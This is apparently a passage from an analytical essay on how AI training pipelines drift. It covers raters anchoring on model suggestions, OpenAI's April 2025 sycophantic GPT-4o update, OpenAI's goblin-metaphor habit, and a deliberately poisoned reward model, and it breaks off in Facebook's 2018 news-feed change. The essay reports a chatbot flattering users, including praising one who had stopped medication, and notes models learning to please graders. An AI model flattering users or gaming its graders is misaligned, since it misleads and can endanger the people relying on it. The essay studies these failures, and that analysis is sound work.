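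The roles also call for different ways of running a pipeline. A company can sensibly drop raters who disagree with it if their role is to extend its own judgement, but if they are supposed to represent the public, dropping them for disagreeing removes the independence that gave them authority. Coyne warns that a company might even advertise its raters' independence while keeping control, so that the designers appear less responsible for harm.

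He recommends separate pipelines for separate questions. The company could decide on the chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge whether a drug dosage is correct, and a representative group could decide how the chatbot should handle political controversies. Someone would still have to decide how much each pipeline counts when they conflict. Coyne replies that a single pipeline already contains a hidden weighting, and that the choice of weights can itself be a matter for extension, evidence or authority.

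### Whether raters have an opinion at all

All three roles assume that the rater has a judgement to give. Survey researchers have doubted this since the 1960s, when they found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question a few months apart. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in two public datasets of chatbot ratings.

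One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot greets them back, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and gave a reworded version 0. Ratings of paired prompts that meant the same thing differed by more than 30 points in about one case in six.

The less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so averaging over many raters can't be relied on to remove such errors, as it could if they were random. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts, so a company that did this as routine data cleaning would also be changing its safety policy.

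That doesn't show the filtered verdicts are better. A rater who gives almost everything 100 will look very consistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale itself. The rewording test used only seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters. It also used scores out of 100, while most RLHF pipelines use comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had tried scores from 1 to 10 but dropped them, partly because raters' standards shifted as the model changed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model.

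Raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the only cause. Age, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company can't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring. It could instead ask each rater a few questions more than once and check whether the answers match.

### When a model suggests the answer

In 2019, the raters at least judged without a model's advice. Many raters now work with models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, raters could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. They checked only a small part of the data. Models then labelled and filtered the rest without further human annotation, and the project kept 26 million of 40 million comparisons.

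People reviewing a model's suggestions tend to accept them, especially when rejecting them takes work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures, including some wrong ones, and presented them all as an AI's output. Half the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall.

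Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the reporting rules. People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. The gap between the two kinds of error fits OpenAI's account of the copying, in which raters relied on whatever was quickest to check. The bonus result suggests that paying for accuracy may not be enough to stop raters from doing this.

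The effect can be much larger when no answer is clearly right. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label the themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Without suggestions, the majority of raters chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When raters saw GPT-4's labels first, that rose to between 81 and 87 percent. They felt more confident but worked no faster. The theme of basing decisions on data went from 4 appearances to 19, which could change a researcher's conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

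The suggestions also raised the model's measured accuracy. On a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues compared it with unassisted raters and 0.79 when they compared it with raters who had seen its answers. Some raters may have learned something useful from the suggestions, but GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons.

This undermines one of the main checks on a pipeline. Ziegler and colleagues could treat agreement between raters as a sign that the raters understood the task, because they had judged separately. Raters who have all seen the same suggestion may agree only because they accepted it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, shows people the model's answer only after they have given their own. People can still use the model's answer to catch things they missed, and the researchers keep a record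 of the original answers.

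## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had some independent human judgement to draw on before it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. In-house experts had talked to the new version, and some thought its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway and began withdrawing it four days later, after users complained of absurd praise. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with people, flattering them or validating their feelings when an honest answer would serve them better.

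### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

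By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April, they started moving all users back to the previous version.

The update combined several candidate changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes, kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. The users most liked a version known inside the company as HH.

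### How a new reward can undo an old one

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several rewards at once. These measure things such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and engineers set the weight of each. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

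The company has not published the rewards or their weights, so the numbers below are invented. A user asks about putting their savings into a café, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. At first there are two rewards, honesty (weight 0.7) and personal touch (0.3). Engineers then add a thumbs-up reward (0.3) and shrink the other two weights proportionally so all three still add up to 1.

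| Invented example | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Personal touch | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Thumbs-up | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with the first two rewards | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Total with all three | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one before the change and lower after it. The honesty scores stay the same, but their weight falls from 0.7 to 0.49. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the ideal policy goes from about 4.5 candid answers for every flattering one to about 1.6 flattering answers for every candid one.

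Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. If the thumbs-up reward has a weight of only 0.2, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.65. Suppose another team improves the model's memory, so that its compliments mention the user's past projects and the flattering answer scores 1 for personal touch. Under the original two rewards, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.65. With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.67. Each team could truthfully have reported that the better answer still scored higher after its own change.

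OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler one, reporting that the teams that examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short statement it published first, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. If the thumbs-up reward alone caused the flattery, engineers could fix it by turning that reward down, but if the combination of changes caused it, they would need to check every future update for similar interactions. Training extra versions of HH, each with one change left out, would show which explanation is right, but neither of OpenAI's statements reports such an experiment.

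### The decision to release

OpenAI tested the combined model as well as its components. The results generally looked good, both in automated tests, including those that measured behaviour, and in A/B tests with a small share of users. But no launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and some were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

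The remaining check was hands-on testing by in-house experts. According to OpenAI, the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but some experts disliked the change in tone and style and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

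The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked. They compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage. Engineers had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had worked, but it couldn't show whether thumbs-ups were a good thing to train on. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this circularity in 2019. The experts' impressions didn't have this problem, so they were worth more than the small number of experts suggested.

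An A/B test also compares whole versions, so users who preferred HH may have liked its memory or fresher knowledge and put up with the compliments.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a much clearer warning than OpenAI does. They report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal test results. But a manager who is told only that a model feels off has far less to go on than if told that it flatters people.

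The two accounts also differ on how much return visits mattered. OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" as one of several things that A/B tests measure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important metric for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

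The people who noticed the fault before the launch had no power to stop the update. Correction worked much better afterwards, when public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it within days, but the repair was incomplete. The company went back to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

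### Whether the pipeline was after approval

The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, said that ChatGPT was there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Yet users' approval shaped the update at three points. Training rewarded answers that users liked, the A/B tests singled out HH as the version users liked, and managers relied on those tests when they decided to launch. HH's success at each point was predictable if one treated the whole pipeline as a single agent seeking approval, but not if one expected it to follow the Model Spec.

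However, this is one episode, and the pipeline's parts explain it equally well: OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, had no test for flattery, and relied on A/B results when deciding to launch. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by removing the thumbs-up reward and continuing to choose between versions by A/B test. If flattery gradually returned over several updates, "approval" would describe well what the whole pipeline pursued, just as "fewer calls" did for the clinic.

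Something slightly similar happened after August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model that users complained was cold. According to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company added touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. By October customers could choose a "friendly" personality. That month Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In this case, people deliberately moved the pipeline back towards what users liked.

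That supports a rival reading, in which the pipeline worked as its owners intended. On this reading, managers wanted people to come back and picked the version that achieved this, much as Facebook had made engagement a target for its news feed in 2018. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, comes close to this view in reporting that management approved the release to prioritise engagement metrics.

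The investigation shows that managers cared about return visits and launched HH despite a warning, but it doesn't quote anyone who wanted flattery. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The quick withdrawal of HH is consistent with OpenAI pursuing either engagement or usefulness, since angry users are bad for engagement too.

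The evidence best supports a narrower criticism, that managers trusted measures of approval over their colleagues' judgement, probably because they took approval as a sign of usefulness. Whether the pipeline had drifted depends on whose intention is the standard. It had drifted from the Model Spec, and for longer than four days, since GG was sycophantic too, but it had not drifted from a goal of more return visits. In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release and by what process. The rival reading would be right if the people who authorised it knew HH flattered users and launched it for its return rate.

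### Do people prefer to be flattered?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users reward flattery, and recent experiments support this only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people used one of four versions of the same OpenAI model to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, this version was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary model and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic version. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the two flattering versions any higher than the ordinary one.

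Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investments and sharing money, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people found it slightly less useful and enjoyable.

Other studies found a clearer preference for flattery, but they compared it with less agreeable alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found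 that people rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality than candid ones and were more willing to use the model again. In its live experiment, the sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

These results are compatible if people dislike getting less agreement than ordinary chatbots provide but don't want more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level users like best. If so, flattery alone may not explain why HH did well with test users, and its other improvements may also have helped. But these experiments were all short and used instructions to make models flattering, whereas OpenAI had trained HH on real users' reactions.

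Developers also learn little about harm from people's ratings. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants considered quarrels from their own lives or from invented scenarios. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they (or the person in the scenario) had been right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the answers more highly.

Conlon and Schwardmann have more reassuring results. Their ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This convergence almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot. Of 249 experts they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive people apart. So ordinary sycophancy may do little damage to many everyday decisions,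 but these results are little evidence of how it affects someone who has stopped taking medication.

### Where the flattery comes from

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested the common belief that human feedback teaches models to flatter. In three large sets of human choices between answers, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

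The datasets differed sharply when users made moral claims that deserved correction. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, it was 2.3 points against agreement. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more like the Chatbot Arena votes, since they also come from people judging answers to their own questions. The problem may therefore be less human feedback itself than asking people to judge answers about themselves.

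Bhattacharjee and colleagues also provide some support for OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Feedback may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after learning to imitate example answers as at the end of training. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choices of training data may therefore matter more than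 users' tastes.

OpenAI also trains its models to imitate ideal answers, some of them written by existing models, so a habit can pass from one generation of models to the next. But none of this rules out the thumbs-up reward as a cause, because the study explains how models become sycophantic in the first place, and OpenAI had to explain why one version was so much worse than the one before it.

### What OpenAI changed

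OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would announce even subtle changes, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try updates early. In its first statement, it had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback.

OpenAI went further with GPT-5. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 percent in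 conversations where users showed signs of distress.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *GPT 5s are alive* that training against detectable flattery may eventually teach models to flatter without anyone noticing. He still considered subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term. His worry applies especially to OpenAI's test scores, because the company trained GPT-5 on a similar score, and a model can learn to please a grader as easily as to please a user.

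Outside researchers have found that milder sycophancy persists. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI. Every model gave more arguments for the view the user leaned towards than against it, and this showed no significant trend in newer models since 2024. GPT-5.4-mini, the ordinary model that gave way so often in Naveed and Fain's test, was released well after OpenAI's promises of 2025. OpenAI seems to have made extreme flattery much rarer without ending its models' everyday tendency to side with the user.

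It is harder to tell whether launch decisions have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, includes tests of emotional reliance but no sycophancy score. In simulated conversations about self-harm, one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave acceptable replies 90.1 percent of the time, down from 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that tests with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The company again had a warning from one test and good results from real users, but this time it got the good results by counting bad replies instead of asking whether people liked them.

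## Goblins in OpenAI's models, 2025 to 2026

While OpenAI was working on flattery, its models were also putting more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the start of the increase to GPT-5.1. A single "little goblin" did no harm, but nobody had asked for the creatures, and the habit grew over several releases before anyone could explain it.

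### A reward for nerdiness

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

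With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise in goblin mentions. The mentions were concentrated in Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, whose system prompt included instructions to be a "playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so on average its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

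The prompt explained some of this, but goblins had also become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. Using Codex, the company's coding agent, researchers compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

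Comparing outputs for the same task was sensible, because requests for fantasy stories would otherwise have distorted the result. But the comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the playful sentences around it.

The word would spread in either case. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how common a trait becomes during training, and it turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off the output, it is

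change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 2 percent of answers mention goblins and one step makes each of those answers 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.02 × 1.5 − 0.02 = 0.01, so the share of answers that mention goblins rises by 1 percentage point, to 3 percent. The formula doesn't depend on why those answers gained probability.

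Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model that solved arithmetic problems while a user suggested an answer. The reward depended only on correctness, yet the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training, and the formula closely tracked the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a related method for finding which training pressures make a trait more common. Somebody has to name a trait before it can be measured in these ways, and at OpenAI that happened because one researcher had noticed the goblins.

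### From one model to the next

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But over the course of training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The model uses the same parameters under every prompt, so an update that makes the model more likely to mention goblins under one prompt can easily do the same under others.

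Goblin mentions spread less evenly among ChatGPT's users. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they rose by 3,881 percent under the Nerdy personality, 737 percent under Quirky and 265 percent under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional, according to figures that PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reads from OpenAI's chart. The habit apparently spread most from Nerdy to other informal styles.

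OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through the training data. Reinforcement learning rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training. Engineers then reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. That makes the model more likely to mention goblins, and if it goes through reinforcement learning again, more of the rewarded answers will contain them.

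The ideal-policy formula for RLHF shows how fast such a loop could grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goblin adds 0.2 to an answer's score and that the KL penalty has strength β = 0.1. One round of training multiplies the odds of a goblin by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the next model learns to imitate this one perfectly and then gets the same training, the odds grow by another factor of 7.4. A habit that starts in 1 answer in 10,000 reaches about 7 in 10,000 after one round, 54 after two and 388 after three. The KL penalty doesn't stop this, because in each round it measures the distance from a new starting model that already has the habit. Companies mix in other data, which would slow the growth.

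This helps to explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of these examples from the effect of any rewards used in GPT-5.5's own training.

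### Finding the habit and treating it

People outside OpenAI had trouble explaining the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from just before OpenAI gave its explanation, collects several guesses, including that some raters loved goblins. The operators of Chatbot Arena could see the rise in their traffic. But when the poster asked GPT-5.5 ten times for its favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", it never answered "goblin". The poster took results like this as evidence that RLHF was not the cause. They were weak evidence, because the habit showed up in metaphors and depended heavily on style, and one-word answers have little room for either.

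OpenAI's routine measurements hadn't pointed to the problem either. Employees kept reporting goblins, and those who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed them immediately.

The company removed the reward that favoured creatures, which addressed the original cause. It also filtered out training data containing creature words, to keep goblin mentions from earlier models from being learned by new ones. Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 mostly treated the symptom. It removed the prompt that produced the most goblins, so mentions under GPT-5.4 dropped at once even though the model itself hadn't changed.

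For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that let users delete it and get the goblins back. PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid that left the root cause alone. That is fair for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had by then removed the reward from the training of later models.

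### What a filter can't see

A word filter works unusually well for goblins because they are visible in the text. OpenAI still had to find out which other creatures to filter, and removing every example that mentioned a frog would have discarded mostly good ones. Related traits can also spread together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when a model learns from number sequences produced by another model with a particular preference, it often picks up similar preferences as well as that one.

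That experiment builds on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. A "teacher" model with a trait writes data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait anyway. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which researchers told the teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out references to the trait, but students trained on the numbers still named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

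Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary sentences. They had a teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrase statements about unrelated subjects, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning or contained a word that hinted at the preference. The student's preference for dolphins still rose 19 points more than that of a student whose teacher had no favourite. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was 18 points. The effect was also strong for eagles, but for three other animals it was weak or not statistically significant.

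A loop like OpenAI's has many steps, so it matters whether such a trait lasts. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to favour owls and tracked the preference through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on number sequences from its predecessor, and a filter let through only digits and punctuation. The original model never mentioned owls in the test. The first teacher mentioned them in every answer, the next generation in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. These rates may be higher than usual, because the researchers chose two of their three starting teachers for how much of their output passed the filter.

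The owl trait faded, while goblins became more common in OpenAI's models. One likely reason is that OpenAI's training kept rewarding creatures, whereas nothing in the owl experiment rewarded owls. The goblins were also visible in the text, which makes them much easier to imitate. If hidden traits in a real pipeline behave like the owl trait, using a filter and removing the reward should leave a remnant that shrinks over time.

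There may be no remnant. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with the prompt from its training and in 12.9 percent with no prompt, compared with 8.9 percent before training. The teacher and student models also need to be closely related, at least when the data consists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between models from two different families. If a company trains new models on its older models' outputs, the models may be related closely enough, but the company may not use LoRA.

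Vo and colleagues give a reason not to rely too much on the tests with no prompt, because they found that a model that doesn't show a trait under one prompt may still have it. Their tenth-generation students also stopped mentioning owls when the system prompt was missing, but the students' internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the original teachers'. Adding one student's shift to the untouched model made it mention owls.

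Filtering text does not stop traits that pass to a model through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student never saw any text from the judge, but in 17 of 48 settings its preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small and often didn't change which animal the student named. To show the scale, the paper describes a shift that changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7 percent. When the researchers removed the part of the scores that differed between judges with different favourites, the transfer disappeared. This supports OpenAI's decision to remove the reward as well as filter the data.

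OpenAI had the advantage of knowing which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that several existing methods for finding or limiting subliminal learning require knowing which trait is passing between the models. A company could compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on data from a source without the trait, but it would still have to choose what to measure.

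### A thousand bad comparisons

The Nerdy reward affected answers outside the setting where engineers used it. A reward model's own preferences can spread in a similar way. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two of the Skywork project's reward models on 1,000 extra comparisons that ranked harmful advice above sound advice, all from a single field, either medicine or finance. One example concerns a two-year-old who has just had her first seizure. It ranks an answer saying there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department above one saying a doctor must see her that day.

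Before this training, one of the models never preferred the harmful answer in 799 test pairs. After training on medical pairs, it did so 86 percent of the time, on average, in seven other fields, including law, careers and home repairs. After training on financial pairs, the figure was 97 percent. As a control, the researchers trained the same model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred. It then preferred harmful answers 9.5 percent of the time.

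The reversal lowered the model's overall score on a standard benchmark only from 83.8 to about 79, which was still higher than the other reward model's score before any tampering. A company that chose between them by that score would have picked the one that rated harmful responses higher.

The experiment shows how easily someone could sabotage a reward model that others download, but it is less informative about accidents. All 1,000 comparisons were deliberately wrong and came in a separate final round. They might do far less damage scattered among millions of good ones. The reversal was also incomplete on broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy with the altered reward model, so they haven't shown that the harm would reach a chatbot's users. Still, filtering out the bad medical pairs after training would be too late,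 and testing only on medical questions would miss most of the damage.

### Drift without a defender

The goblins are a clear case of drift. The habit lasted at least five months, and no participant wanted it. The flattering update arguably gave managers the return visits they wanted, but nobody at OpenAI stood to gain from goblins.

The goblins are much weaker evidence of an agent than the clinic's retraining program, which got around the ban on a soothing phrase. Nothing in OpenAI's pipeline is known to have got around an attempt to remove the goblins. GPT-5.5 was in training before the company found the cause, so the rise of goblins in that model wasn't a return after a fix. Raccoons and pigeons were already in the data when researchers searched it, so they weren't replacements for the goblins. A biased reward and reused outputs explain everything OpenAI reports.

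OpenAI could have tested whether the pipeline had a goal by banning creature words while keeping the reward. If the models had then started mentioning wizards instead of goblins, it would have made sense to say that the pipeline pursued playfulness and that goblins had only been a means to it. OpenAI removed the reward instead, which was the better fix.

The correction channel worked, but slowly. Unlike the raters of 2019, employees who noticed the goblins could reach people with the power to change the training. But the next model was already under way, so the fix came too late for it. Returning to an older version, as OpenAI had done with the flattering update, would have left the goblins in the fine-tuning data, where the next model could learn to imitate them.

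## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed

Like the people who reported goblins at OpenAI, Facebook employees noticed a pipeline was going wrong and told colleagues who could change it. But the fault came with a result the company wanted, and some of the main corrections took more than two years.

In January 2018, Facebook (now Meta) changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the personalised list people see when they open the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that his product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

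Facebook also had a less public reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The investigation draws on internal documents, many of which became public through Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager turned whistleblower.

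### How a reaction affects the feed

The pipeline starts with users, who like, share and comment on posts. Models learn from this activity to predict how people will respond to new posts. In its announcement, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Will Show Less Content From Publishers & Brands In News Feed*, Facebook promised to predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher up. A formula combines the predictions with other signals into one score for each post in each user's feed. Filters then lower the scores of posts that look harmful, a step Facebook calls demotion. Engineers test changes to the pipeline by measuring their effect on the company's metrics, and executives approve or reject the big changes.

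The new metric was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, gives the weights from an internal note of December 2017. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" and a reshare without added text were each worth 5. A reply to an event invitation was worth 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare, usually one with at least about five words, was worth 30. Hagey and Horwitz give the same figures except for event replies, which they put at 5 or 30.

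Suppose the models predict the following responses to two posts if Facebook shows each to 1,000 people. The numbers are invented, and the real ranking score included many other signals.

| Response | Points each | Photo of a new puppy | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 | 20 |
| "Love" reactions | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| "Angry" reactions | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 10 |
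| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Total points | | 210 | 410 |

The attack post gets nearly twice as many points as the puppy post, despite getting fewer than half as many responses. Most of the difference in points comes from the comments. If angry reactions were worth zero points, the attack post would still score higher, by 310 to 210.

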